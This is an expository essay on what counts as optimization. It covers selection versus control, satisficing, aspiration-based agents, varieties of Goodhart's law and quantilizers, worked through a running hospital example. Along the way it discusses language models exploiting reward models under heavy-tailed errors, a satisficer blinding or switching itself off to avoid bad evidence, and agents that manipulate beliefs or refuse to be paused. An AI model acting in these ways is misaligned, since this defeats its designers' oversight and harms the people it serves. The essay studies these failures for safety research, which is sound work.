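A guided missile can be very good at hitting its target without searching through any alternatives, so it would not count as an optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' definition. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski thinks that "optimizer" covers two different things and that this definition includes only one of them.

In *selection*, a process tries out candidates, evaluates each one and discards most of them. Only the final choice matters. In *control*, there is just one attempt. A heat-seeking missile gets one flight. It steers by what its sensors detect, and each turn affects where it can go next. Choosing among the six plans on paper is selection. Running the emergency department on a busy night is control, since a nurse sent to one ward can't also be in another and nobody can run the night again.

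Selection doesn't have to find the best candidate. Demski's simplest example is a filter that accepts some candidates and rejects the rest. At the opposite extreme, a process can check candidates so easily that it checks them all and outputs the maximum. Control doesn't require finding the best action either. A thermostat that turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21 keeps a room comfortable without comparing alternatives. But a controller can also be a maximizer, like Tarsney's agent, which follows the best strategy through a tree of decisions.

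Many systems combine search and control. A chess program has only one chance at each game, so playing is control, but it chooses each move by searching through many possible moves and evaluating them in its model of the game. Such a system can maximize perfectly over the options in its model and still steer the real world badly. A hospital system built this way would be less reliable than the chess program, because the plan that scores best in a simulation may fail on the ward.

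The distinction also affects how optimization is measured in bits. For a selection process, a random candidate is a fairly clear baseline. A controller takes only one path, so the measurement depends on an assumption about what would have happened without it. Suppose an unheated room would be within a degree of 20°C for one hour in sixteen. At a moment when the thermostat has the room in that range, the result counts as 4 bits. A different assumption about the unheated room would give a different number.

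Demski doesn't claim the line between selection and control is sharp. A gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts can try any of them at any time, as in selection, but every try costs money, as in control. He suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analyzing a system rather than two kinds of system, and says he is still somewhat confused about it.

### Does natural selection maximize?

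Evolution is a good test of these ideas because people often describe it as if it were trying to make organisms as fit as possible. Fitness is roughly how many surviving offspring an organism leaves, and variants that leave more become more common. Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as an example of a base optimizer that selects organisms for fitness "to a first approximation", though they note in a footnote that the reality is more complicated.

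Some of the complications appear even in simple models. Suppose a gene has two versions, and animals that carry one of each leave 10 offspring for every 8 that other animals leave. If mating is random, selection pushes the population toward equal shares of the two versions. Half the animals then carry both versions, and the average is 9. It can't reach 10 because parents with both versions keep having some young with only one. Selection has produced the highest average possible under random mating, but not the best combination of genes in every animal. Whether selection counts as maximizing here depends on which options one thinks were available.

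In other cases selection makes the average worse. Suppose every animal leaves 5 offspring, plus 3 times the share of the group that helps others, and helping reduces an animal's own offspring by 1. If everyone helps, each leaves 5 + 3 − 1 = 7. But in any mixed group, an animal that doesn't help leaves one more than an animal that does, so selfishness spreads until nobody helps and everyone leaves 5. Selection favors the variant that reproduces faster at every step, but the population ends up less fit.

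There may be no consistent ranking for the process to move up. *Optimization* mentions that one version of a gene can beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first. Yudkowsky argues that one can't interpret the process as optimizing while it goes around such a loop.

Natural selection is therefore an improver under some conditions, and whether it improves anything depends on the score. It also has no foresight, and *Optimisation* (2026) warns against confusing behavior guided by predictions with behavior that selection has favored for its results. Yudkowsky's 2008 measure applies to evolution wherever there is a stable ranking. But a wiki entry he edited in May 2026, also called *Optimization*, describes an optimization process as searching for actions and plans predicted to hit an improbable target. Taken literally, the newer wording excludes evolution, which doesn't predict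 anything.

### The five cases compared

| Case | Yudkowsky's bits (2008) | Flint's optimizing system | Search as Hubinger and colleagues define it | Demski's distinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Gets bits if low counts as good, but needs no goal to explain it | Yes, weakly | No | Neither |
| Thermostat | Yes, given a guess about the unheated room | Yes, together with the heater and the room | No | Control |
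| Gradient descent | Yes, compared with random weights | Yes, within its basin | Yes | Selection |
| Natural selection | Yes, where the ranking is stable | Only where a population returns to the same traits | By analogy | Selection |
| One lucky draw of F | 6.6 for the result, about 1.0 for the act | No | No | Neither |

The ball is the most awkward case. *Defining optimization* counts simple systems that settle into a fixed state as optimizers, but calls them boring and focuses on agents. Natural selection qualifies only by analogy in the fourth column, because nothing in nature stores and consults a fitness function.

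All these definitions require direction, meaning that some ranking or target distinguishes the states a process tends toward from the rest. Yudkowsky's measure explicitly includes improbability, and Flint's definition includes it by requiring a small target. Flint also requires robustness to disturbance, which Yudkowsky treats as a sign of optimization when the outcome stays predictable although the steps don't. Hubinger and colleagues require neither improbability nor robustness, since an internal search through three easy candidates would meet their definition.

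None of these definitions requires a system to choose from the argmax, and maximizing doesn't guarantee the features they do require. The program that prints F and switches off has no robustness, and if F made up 99 percent of the suggestions in the box, choosing it would take almost no selection pressure. Knowing only that the hospital's system is an optimizer in one of these senses, we can't tell whether it will stop at C or go on to F.

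## Satisficing: choosing something good enough

Some decision-makers deliberately settle for less than the best option. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Herbert Simon (1955) described how people might choose with limited information and calculating ability, and a year later he named this behavior *satisficing*. In economic theory, people were supposed to list every option, work out the possible consequences and rank them all. Simon knew of no evidence that anyone does this, or could do it, when a choice is at all complex.

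In Simon's model, a person considers only some of the available options. A threshold separates satisfactory outcomes from unsatisfactory ones. When options come up one at a time, the person takes the first satisfactory one and stops looking. The threshold can move over a series of choices.

Simon's main example is somebody selling a house who regards any price over $15,000 as satisfactory. In another, a chess player who finds a forced checkmate generally plays it without worrying about whether there is a second one. Simon tried this kind of search on two middle-game positions. There are about 10²⁴ legal sequences of 16 moves, eight by each player, but he needed to examine fewer than 100 of them because he looked for clearly won positions instead of the best move.

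The same saving is possible outside chess. A planner with a limited workforce and steel supply can check whether a plan stays within both limits, and can treat a minimum payoff as a third limit. Once a plan meets all three, the planner doesn't need to find out whether another has a higher payoff.

### Two offers for a house

An obvious objection is that any sensible seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, even if both prices are satisfactory. Simon answered that offers may arrive one at a time, so the seller has to accept or refuse the first before seeing the second. He also answered that the extra money might matter so little to the seller that treating the two prices as equal is a fair approximation.

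Neither answer covers a seller who has both offers in hand and could use the extra $9,000, and philosophers disagree about whether it can be rational for that seller to take the lower offer. Michael Slote holds that it can be rational to knowingly take less than the best because what one takes is good enough. Michael Byron and others reply that this is rational only as a means to something better overall. If the seller wants to be finished today, or wants the house to go to the young couple who offered less, then the lower offer is the best one once we count everything the seller cares about.

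This dispute is about what a rational agent may do, so it can't settle what a particular agent will do. A program that accepts the first price above $15,000 will accept it whether or not satisficing is rational.

Simon's own position partly resembles Byron's. He wrote that to compare two ways of deciding, we usually have to construct a broader standard that covers both, and in an appendix he showed how a seller could calculate the best threshold. Suppose a seller gets one offer a day, equally likely to be $14,000, $16,000 or $18,000, and must sell her house by the third day. On the third day she takes whatever offer comes, which is $16,000 on average, so on the second day she should refuse anything lower. Reaching the second day is therefore worth (18,000 + 16,000 + 16,000) / 3, or about $16,667, so on the first day she should refuse anything lower than that.

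Like the lamp buyer who counts the cost of each visit, this seller uses a threshold but is a maximizer. She also needs to know the odds of every offer on every remaining day, and Simon argued that people usually lack such knowledge. A more ordinary seller starts with a high price and adjusts it in response to the offers she gets, without calculating any probabilities.

Whether the ordinary seller does badly depends on the situation. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, surveyed more than 60 years of research and found two traditions whose researchers had largely lost touch with each other. Researchers in the first study problems in which the decision-maker knows all the options, the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Satisficing typically does worse than optimizing on these problems. Researchers in the second study problems too large to solve, or in which nobody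 can foresee everything that might happen. Nobody can identify the best option in such cases, so maximizing isn't possible, and a simple threshold can do better than more complex methods.

### A threshold that moves

Simon suggested that the threshold rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. Lowering the threshold ensures that the search eventually succeeds. Someone who can't find a satisfactory option may also keep the same threshold and search more widely, which Simon called being more persistent.

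The direction in which the threshold moves makes a large difference in the hospital example. Suppose the system starts with a threshold of 6, searches from A upward, and raises the threshold by one point each time it finds an acceptable plan. It first takes C. With thresholds of 7 and 8 it takes D, with 9 it takes E, and with 10 it takes F. At every stage the system accepts the first plan that is good enough, but over the whole series it is an improver, and it ends at the maximizer's choice. Simon described the adjustment only vaguely, and with more than six options the threshold might stop rising long before it reached the top. Still, how restrained a satisficing system is depends on how its threshold is set.

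Computer scientists have studied thresholds in slot-machine problems, in which a player can learn what each machine pays only by trying it. One rule, Risk-sensitive Satisficing, stops exploring once it finds an action that exceeds the threshold, according to *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits* (2025). *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) describes the value the rule gives each action as the action's share of past trials multiplied by how far the action is above or below the threshold.

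Suppose the player has used one machine 80 times for an average payout of 0.7, and a second machine 20 times for an average of 0.8. If the threshold is 0.6, the first machine has a value of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and the second 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. A player who always picks the higher value will stay with the worse machine, because it is familiar and good enough. If the threshold is 0.75, only the second machine exceeds it, so the player switches to that machine and stays there, as a maximizer would.

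If the threshold is 0.9, both machines fall short. Multiplying a shortfall by a larger share makes it worse, so each machine's value falls as the player uses it more. With the same average payouts, the player keeps switching between the machines indefinitely, using the second about two-thirds of the time. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* shows that exploration fails to settle when the threshold is too high. It also examines systems that adjust the threshold based on their observations.

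### Five rules under one name

Simon's house seller knows the price before accepting an offer. But when an option's result is uncertain, "good enough" could refer to the average result or to the result that actually occurs. At least five rules are called satisficing. In the table, X is the result, such as a number of paperclips, t is the threshold, and E[X] is the expected value of X.

| Rule | What the system does |
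|---|---|
| First acceptable | Goes through the options in some order and takes the first that meets t |
| Random acceptable | Chooses at random among the options that meet t |
| Expected level | Is content with any option for which E[X] is at least t, in effect scoring options by min(E[X], t) |
| Capped utility | Maximizes E[min(X, t)], so that any result above t counts only as t |
| Band | Accepts only options whose expected result lies between a floor and a ceiling |

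The threshold rule in earlier sections is the first-acceptable rule, but writers on AI risk often mean the expected-level rule, which is met once the expected result reaches the target. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong (2011) imagines a machine that makes paperclips and has a target of 9. Once it is 90 percent sure that it has made 10, the expected number is 9, so it has met its target. A machine with its utility capped at 9 would not stop there, because its expected utility is only 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. It can raise that figure by recounting the paperclips, and Armstrong expects it to do so obsessively.

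A commenter on Armstrong's post separated these two rules with a gamble. Suppose a machine has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of getting 10¹⁰¹ paperclips and otherwise gets none. The expected number is 10, so the gamble satisfies an expected-level machine with a threshold of 9, although the machine will almost certainly get nothing. For a machine with utility capped at 9 paperclips, the prize counts as only 9, so the gamble is worth 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰, far less than nine paperclips for certain. The commenter found the capped version the more natural reading of "satisficer", and it is the more natural one for someone who simply needs nine paperclips.

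The capped version is still a maximizer, because it maximizes expected utility with a utility function that stops rising at t. Suppose the hospital's plan C fails one time in 100 and plan F fails one time in 1,000, and a failed plan scores 0. With a cap of 6, C has an expected utility of 5.94 and F has 5.994, so the system chooses F. It gains nothing by scoring above 6, but it prefers the plan that is more likely to reach 6, however small the difference.

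The expected-level rule doesn't maximize expected utility for any utility function over numbers of paperclips. With a threshold of 9, a machine following the rule prefers 9 paperclips to 8. Now suppose the machine gets 100 paperclips if a coin lands heads, and either the 9 or the 8 if it lands tails. The expected numbers are 54.5 and 54. Both are above the threshold, so the machine no longer has a preference, which violates the independence axiom.

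A machine following the expected-level rule also checks the threshold only when it chooses, and later evidence may lower its estimate. A designer could require that the estimate never fall below the threshold afterward, but another comment on Armstrong's post warns that the machine could meet this requirement by blinding itself or switching itself off, because it would then receive no unfavorable evidence.

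A commenter in the same discussion proposed the band rule, which gives a machine a utility of 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. A reply objected that this is just another maximizer with a bounded utility function. That would be correct if the band applied to the number of paperclips the machine actually makes, but it applies to the expected number. Results of 0 and 20 paperclips are both outside the band, but a fair coin toss between them has an expected result of 10, which is inside. The machine therefore prefers the coin toss to either of its outcomes. No expected-utility maximizer can do that, because it values the coin toss at the average of the two outcomes' utilities, and an average is never higher than both.

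### Which acceptable option?

Often several options meet a threshold. At a threshold of 6, the hospital can accept plans C, D, E and F. The result for patients depends on how the system picks among them.

| How the system picks | Average true value |
|---|---|
| First acceptable plan, from A upward | 6 |
| Each acceptable plan equally likely | −1 |
| In proportion to the base probabilities | 5.3 |
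| The acceptable plan with the highest proxy score | −20 |

The second figure is (6 + 7 + 3 − 20) / 4. The third is the same average weighted by how common each plan is:

(0.25 × 6 + 0.10 × 7 + 0.04 × 3 − 0.01 × 20) / 0.40 = 5.3.

A clerk would get this average by drawing suggestions from the box until one scored at least 6. F does much less harm under this method because it makes up only a fortieth of the acceptable suggestions, whereas giving each acceptable option an equal chance would raise F's share to a quarter. All four methods choose a suggestion that meets the same threshold.

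Capping the proxy score at 6 doesn't help in the original table, where the result of every plan is certain. C, D, E and F then tie, and something other than the objective has to break the tie. A satisficer faces such ties constantly. A maximizer can face them too, but as one comment on Armstrong's post points out, they are rare when the scores are not capped.

Armstrong returned to the subject in 2015 and argued that the real problem with satisficers is that their behavior is undefined. In one of his examples, a machine needs an expected utility of 0.5 and can get it by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. But it would also meet its target if it first sent out a subagent to turn the universe into cream cheese and then pressed the button. A threshold doesn't define the "minimum" that people tend to imagine a satisficer doing, so designers who want minimal effort or minimal side effects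 have to specify them separately.

Simon had noticed a mild form of the problem in chess. If several moves lead to checkmate, he thought it would be very hard to predict which one a player would choose, because no theory predicted the order in which players examine moves. The house seller is easier to predict because the offers arrive in a definite order. Artinger and colleagues note that the first acceptable option is the best so far. Simon later thought "best so far" summed up satisficing better than "good enough".

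Adding standards can usefully narrow the set of acceptable options. Simon allowed a separate threshold for each thing a person cares about, such as a job's salary, climate and prestige, so that nobody has to decide how much salary a better climate is worth. If the hospital also required that no plan reduce the number of registered patients, it would exclude F, assuming F works by keeping the sickest people off the register. A random choice among C, D and E would then have an average true value of about 5.3.

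A commenter on Armstrong's post argued more generally that people care about hundreds of things, many of them connected, so a system that had to bring a good share of them up to standard could not easily ruin the rest. That is plausible, but it depends on which things the designers list. E would still pass both of the hospital's tests, although it does much less for patients than C or D, and adding another standard may not rule anything out if somebody can meet it by falsifying a record.

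A ceiling is another way to exclude plans. With a floor of 6 and a ceiling of 8, only C and D remain, and a random choice between them averages 6.5, the best result so far. The ceiling helps here because the bad plans have the highest proxy scores. If the plan that scored 6 were the harmful one, a ceiling would make a random choice more likely to pick it by removing some of the alternatives.

### Aspirations in place of objectives

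SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, uses the freedom left when a goal has many acceptable solutions. Its agents receive constraints to satisfy, called aspirations, instead of an objective to maximize. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) present an algorithm for such agents, which they corrected slightly in 2025.

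The user picks one or more quantities to keep track of and specifies which totals are acceptable. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to buy ten pieces of fruit, either oranges or apples or some of each, for at most one euro per piece. If o is the number of oranges, a the number of apples and c the cost in euros, the acceptable totals are

{(o, a, c) : o, a ≥ 0; c ≤ o + a = 10}.

Seven oranges and three apples for 9 euros would be good enough for the agent, and so would ten apples for 10 euros. An eleventh apple would be too many, even if it were free. The agent gains nothing by getting a lower price, and it never has to combine oranges, apples and euros into a single score.

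The set of acceptable totals has to be convex, meaning that any point on a straight line between two acceptable totals is also acceptable. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between two courses of action gets, on average, the midpoint of their totals. Convexity ensures that mixing two acceptable courses gives another acceptable course.

The agent has a model of its surroundings that lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability of every next state. It uses this model to calculate which expected totals it can still reach. Describing all of them exactly would be complicated, so the algorithm uses a few reference policies, one more than the number of quantities. For three quantities it uses four policies, whose expected totals form the corners of a pyramid. The agent can reach any expected total inside the pyramid by mixing these policies.

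At each step, the agent first selects one action by any method its designers like, then selects others that can balance it. It gives each candidate action its own set of totals to aim for afterward. It then assigns the candidates probabilities that make the first action as likely as possible while keeping the average total within the current acceptable set. It draws an action using these probabilities, carries it out, observes the result, and moves or shrinks the acceptable set so that it stays within reach. For example, if an action was certain to get the agent four oranges for 3 euros, then after taking it the agent can aim for six more pieces of fruit for at most 7 euros.

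Dima and colleagues prove that, with this procedure, the agent's expected totals will fall within the original set as long as the set includes at least one expected total that the agent can reach and the reference policies are suitable. They couldn't prove how long it takes to find suitable reference policies, although their experiments suggest that the work grows only in proportion to the number of quantities.

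The promise applies only to averages. Suppose a stall charges either 80 cents or 1.20 euros per apple, with equal chances. Ten apples cost 10 euros on average, which satisfies the aspiration, but half the time the agent will pay 12. The proof also assumes that the agent knows all the relevant probabilities, that it can observe the current state, that there are finitely many states, and that it never returns to one it has left. For a task with a deadline, including the time in the description of each state meets the last requirement but makes the model larger. Dima and colleagues suggest that agents without a complete model could learn the reference policies by trial and error, but they report only preliminary results, for tasks with a single quantity.

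The algorithm still requires some maximization when a task involves a single quantity. One of the two reference policies then minimizes that quantity and the other maximizes it, so the planner has to work out what a maximizer would do, even though the agent need not do it.

### Spending the leftover freedom

Satisfying an aspiration on average isn't enough for safety. Suppose the hospital asks for an expected proxy score of exactly 6. Plan C meets this, but an agent could also meet it by tossing a coin between A and F, since (2 + 10) / 2 = 6. The true value of C is 6, while the coin toss has an expected true value of (2 − 20) / 2 = −9.

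Safety therefore depends on how the agent uses its free choice. Dima and colleagues discuss several criteria for choosing. One is to prefer actions whose total varies little. This favors C, whose score is certain, over the coin toss, whose score is always four points away from its average. Another is to stay close to a default policy, such as one learned from watching people do similar work. If the base distribution is the default, always choosing C departs from it by 2 bits and always choosing F by 6.6 bits.

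A third criterion, *disordering potential*, measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it malfunctioned or tried to. It would be 3 bits if the agent could choose among eight futures and then had no further influence, and zero if only one future were possible. Dima and colleagues relate this loosely to power-seeking, because an agent that controls more of its surroundings can disorder more of them.

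They advise against choosing the action that scores best on these criteria, since that would bring back the maximization they want to avoid. They propose a weighted lottery in which safer-looking actions are more likely to be chosen. They also argue that choosing randomly among adequate actions is itself a protection, because a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way. That holds when harmful actions are a small share of the adequate ones. In the hospital example, a quarter of the acceptable plans are harmful, which is why a random choice among the acceptable plans averaged −1.

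Some later proposals keep an objective but have the system pursue it less strictly. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) describes an agent that "softly" maximizes people's power to achieve their various goals, meaning it is more likely to choose better options but not certain to choose the best one. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) refines the measure of power and also uses soft maximization. The 2025 paper found promising behavior in a small simulated world, but its list of possible side effects includes manipulating people's beliefs and occasionally refusing to be paused. It calls for independent attempts to break the design. Soft maximization doesn't eliminate either side effect, since both can raise the score.

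Developers also might not use such agents. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers satisficers that take the first acceptable option and says they are unlikely to be cost-effective, because satisficing limits the agent's planning everywhere, including where there is no danger. How much performance they appear to lose depends on the measure. In the hospital example, searching from A upward with a threshold of 6 scores four points lower than maximizing on the proxy but 26 points higher on true value, so a developer who can see only the proxy would record a loss.

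## Whether a proxy fails only when it is maximized

The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. Writers on AI call this *Goodhart's law* and apply it to any system that selects by a proxy. In the hospital example, the maximizer and the five-step improver both ended at plan F, so improvers can have this problem too.

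*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which a proxy can fail. In its basic model, a regulator who can't measure the true goal sets a cutoff and permits every state whose proxy score reaches it. A satisficer sorts its options the same way, so the best-known classification of these failures doesn't assume a maximizer.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

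In *regressional* Goodhart, the proxy equals the true value plus some noise, and high-scoring options tend to be those whose noise raised their score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest player is rarely the best. Any selection by the proxy produces this effect. If the hospital tries out its plans for a month and keeps the higher-scoring half, those plans will probably score a little worse the next month. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this failure unavoidable for any inexact measure.

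*Extremal* Goodhart happens when selection reaches unusual cases where the usual link between proxy and true value breaks. People may have fitted too simple a rule to the cases they had seen, or the world may work differently beyond some point. Wind speed, for example, varies with height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer. The failure requires enough selection to get past the point where the link breaks. On the hospital's table, that point is between D and E, and reaching E takes 4.3 bits of selection pressure.

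*Causal* Goodhart comes from intervening and doesn't require selection among options. Raising students' grades by hand doesn't teach them anything, and building many windmills in a windy place slows the wind there. A clerk who takes five minutes off every recorded wait improves the proxy without improving care, whether the aim is the shortest wait in the country or just one below the official target. Manheim and Garrabrant add that extreme interventions can still be less effective than moderate ones.

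*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with different goals. In a possibly untrue story about colonial India, the authorities paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began to breed them. A breeder who wanted only enough money to pay the rent would have done the same. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, even weak selection by such an agent is enough to hijack the regulator's own selection.

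These mechanisms often occur together. Plan F is an extremal failure because it is rare and unlike the plans that made waiting times look trustworthy. It is also a causal failure because it works by tampering with the register. If a staff member wrote it to win a prize for the best suggestion, it is adversarial as well.

### The extremal argument, premise by premise

People who worry about powerful optimizers usually have the extremal mechanism in mind. Written out, the argument has five premises:

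1. The system chooses by a proxy.
2. The proxy tracks true value among ordinary options, which is why people trusted it.
3. Many of the options with the very highest proxy scores are harmful.
4. The system selects hard enough to reach those options.
5. Nothing else removes them before the system acts.

If all five premises hold, the system is likely to do harm. Only premise 4 depends on whether the system is a maximizer. A maximizer chooses the highest-scoring option on its list, so it satisfies this premise whenever that option is harmful. Other systems satisfy it if they select strongly enough for high scores.

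Premise 3 needs scrutiny because a proxy can become much less informative at high scores without the high-scoring options being harmful, or even worse than average. Whether they are depends on how the proxy's errors behave.

### When the error is ordinary noise

Suppose the proxy score M is the true value V plus an error X that is independent of V. If V and X are both normal (the familiar bell curve) with a mean of zero, then

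E[V | M = m] = m × var(V) / (var(V) + var(X)).

The variance, written var, measures how widely a quantity spreads around its average. If value and error have equal variances, a plan that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2, and one that scores 8 has an expected true value of 4. If the error's variance is three times that of the value, the expected true values are 1 and 2.

Plans selected by such a proxy turn out less good than they looked, but the selection does no harm on average, because each further point of proxy score still adds the same amount of expected value. *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest kind of Goodhart to beat, since anyone who knows the two variances can use the formula to correct the scores. The correction wouldn't change which plan scores highest. In this model a maximizer does better than any satisficer, so there is no reason to restrain it.

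### When huge errors are not so rare

The result depends on how quickly very large errors become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve; a standard example is financial returns. A normal distribution is *light-tailed* because its chance of extreme values falls much faster.

Suppose half of all plans are good, with a true value of 1, and half are bad, with a true value of −1. For good and bad plans alike, the error is at least 1 and exceeds any larger number x with probability 1/x². A system draws plans at random and accepts one that scores at least t.

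| Threshold t | Share of plans that reach it | Average true value of those plans |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 56% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 16% | 0.60 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.02 |

A little selection helps a lot, but further selection undoes the gain. To score 100, a good plan needs an error of 99 and a bad plan needs 101. Errors that large are almost equally rare (about 1 in 9,800 and 1 in 10,200), so a score of 100 is almost no evidence of which kind of plan it is. If the error were instead normal, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, about 99.9 percent of the plans that scored at least 3 would be good.

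Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this result. As t grows without limit,

E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V],

so the expected true value of the selected options falls back to the average for unselected ones. The theorem has four conditions:

- The error and the true value are independent.
- The true value has a finite average.
- The error is *subexponential*, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. When two independent errors have a very large sum, it is nearly always because one of them is very large.
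- The true value has a lighter tail than the error. The chance that V exceeds t, divided by the chance that X does, must shrink faster than 1/t.

They also prove a counterpart for errors with light enough tails. In that case, the expected true value grows without limit as the threshold rises, provided the true value has no upper limit and is independent of the error.

Neither theorem involves a maximum. The condition "at least t" describes a satisficer that draws from the base distribution until something meets its threshold, and Kwa and colleagues point out in a footnote that their model could represent such an agent. With heavy-tailed errors, a satisficer gains almost nothing from selecting if its threshold is high enough, but in the example above it does very well with a threshold of 2.

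"Catastrophic" in the paper's title means that all this selection achieves nothing, though the outcome need not be a disaster. When error and true value are independent, a higher true value always makes the threshold easier to reach, so the selected options can't be worse on average than unselected ones. They can be worse only if large errors go together with low true value. This happens in plan F, because keeping the sickest people off the register both improves the score and harms patients.

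The reassuring result for light-tailed errors can also fail when the error depends on the true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exactly right except for middling plans, those with true values between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of true value and is never heavy-tailed, but almost every plan with an extremely high score is a middling plan with a large error. They state that the expected true value of the selected plans goes to 0 as the score threshold rises. It actually goes to 1, because the middling plans with true values closest to 1 need the smallest errors to pass the threshold. Their point still holds, since the expected true value stays bounded, whereas it would grow without limit if the error were independent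 of the true value.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also starts from a proxy equal to the goal plus an error, and reaches similar conclusions. With normal errors, it finds only a very weak form of Goodhart's law. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. In the table above, too, a higher score goes with a lower average value from a threshold of 2 upward.

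Kwa and colleagues focus mainly on *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a common way to train language models. Developers ask people which of two responses they prefer, train a *reward model* to predict their choices, and then train the language model to score highly on it. They usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, hoping that staying close to the original behavior will prevent the language model from exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

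This hope fails when errors are heavy-tailed. In the example above, an error greater than 10,000 occurs once in 100 million draws, and such errors average 20,000. Suppose a trained model produces one of these errors one time in 1,000 and otherwise behaves like the original. Its average score rises by about 20, but its KL divergence from the original is only about 0.015 bits. Larger and rarer errors would allow a higher average score and an even smaller divergence. Training wouldn't necessarily produce such a model. Kwa and colleagues describe these models as one family of high scorers, and think reward and divergence would more likely both keep growing.

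They also looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models, by scoring 30,000 sequences of random tokens (word fragments) and 16,000 short texts from a language model. The scores looked roughly normal in most of the tests, with one ambiguous result. When they searched for inputs with unusually high scores, they found only modest scores, on inputs the language model would almost never have written. They could not search the whole space, and they warn that future rewards may come from sources with heavier tails. Still, heavy-tailed error is probably not the main problem with reward models of this kind.

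### Quantilizers

A designer who sets a threshold on the proxy score may not know how rarely it is reached. In the table above, a threshold of 2 was easy and 100 was extreme, but the designer could not tell this from the numbers alone. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed setting the rarity instead. Her *quantilizer* samples at random from the top-scoring fraction q of a base distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the idea, suggests a base distribution that weights actions by how likely a person would be to take them.

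With q = 0.4, the hospital's quantilizer draws from plans C, D, E and F, which together make up 40 percent of the box. It keeps their relative frequencies, so each is 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as likely as in a blind draw. If the cutoff falls partway through a plan's share of the box, the quantilizer includes only as much of that share as it needs to reach q.

Write D(a) for the chance of option a under the base distribution and Q(a) for its chance under the quantilizer. Then Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every option. Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by the cost and adding up over all the options gives

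Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a).

The expected harm from using the quantilizer is therefore at most 1/q times the expected harm from drawing from the base distribution. With q = 0.1 it is at most ten times as high, and with q = 0.01 at most a hundred times. The bound covers even harms that the designers never thought of, provided that the base distribution rarely causes them. According to MIRI, Taylor also shows that no other strategy with the same limit on expected harm scores higher on the system's own objective.

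| Rule | Chance of F | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind draw (q = 1) | 0.01 | 4.6 | 3.92 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.4 | 0.025 | 6.9 | 5.3 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.15 | 0.07 | 8.4 | 4.1 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.05 | 0.2 | 9.2 | −1.6 |
| Maximizer | 1 | 10 | −20 |

Suppose the only harm is the 20 points that patients lose under F. A blind draw then has an expected harm of 0.01 × 20 = 0.2. With q = 0.05, the quantilizer's expected harm is 0.2 × 20 = 4, which is twenty times as much and the most the bound allows.

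The quantilizer with q = 0.05 isn't a maximizer, since it usually chooses E over the higher-scoring F, yet it does worse for patients than a blind draw. The one with q = 0.4 does better. A designer couldn't tell from the proxy scores that 0.4 is a safe setting and 0.05 a dangerous one, and a designer who watched only the proxy would keep lowering q.

The bound is only as good as the base distribution. If ordinary actions already have an unacceptable expected harm, a bound of 1/q times that harm is even less acceptable. Imitating people gives some protection if they rarely do terrible things, but if the base distribution consists of an AI model's own outputs, its safety needs separate evidence.

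Repeated use also weakens the bound. With q = 0.05, the hospital's quantilizer has a 20 percent chance of choosing F each time it runs. Over ten runs, the chance of getting F at least once is 89 percent, compared with about 10 percent for ten blind draws. The problem is worse for harms that take a series of actions, because a 0.1-quantilizer that makes ten separate decisions can be up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as the base distribution to produce a particular sequence. Applying the rule once to a whole plan avoids this multiplication but requires a base distribution over whole plans.

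Some tasks need a rare plan. If only one plan in a million would cure a disease, the quantilizer needs a q of about a millionth to have a good chance of choosing it, and its bound then allows up to a million times the expected harm of a plan drawn from the base distribution. If nobody would have proposed the plan, its base probability is zero and the quantilizer can't choose it at any q.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found that a base distribution may look harmless only because large gains offset its large costs. Suppose half the options score 1 and turn out 100 points better than their score, while the other half score 2 and turn out 100 points worse. The errors cancel out on average if an option is drawn at random. But a quantilizer with q = 0.5 draws only from the second half, so its result is always 100 points worse than the score.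 The cost bound still holds, but the base distribution's expected cost was already 50 points, hidden by equally large gains. Quantilizing therefore gives a useful guarantee of good performance only if there is a limit to how far the proxy can underrate an option.

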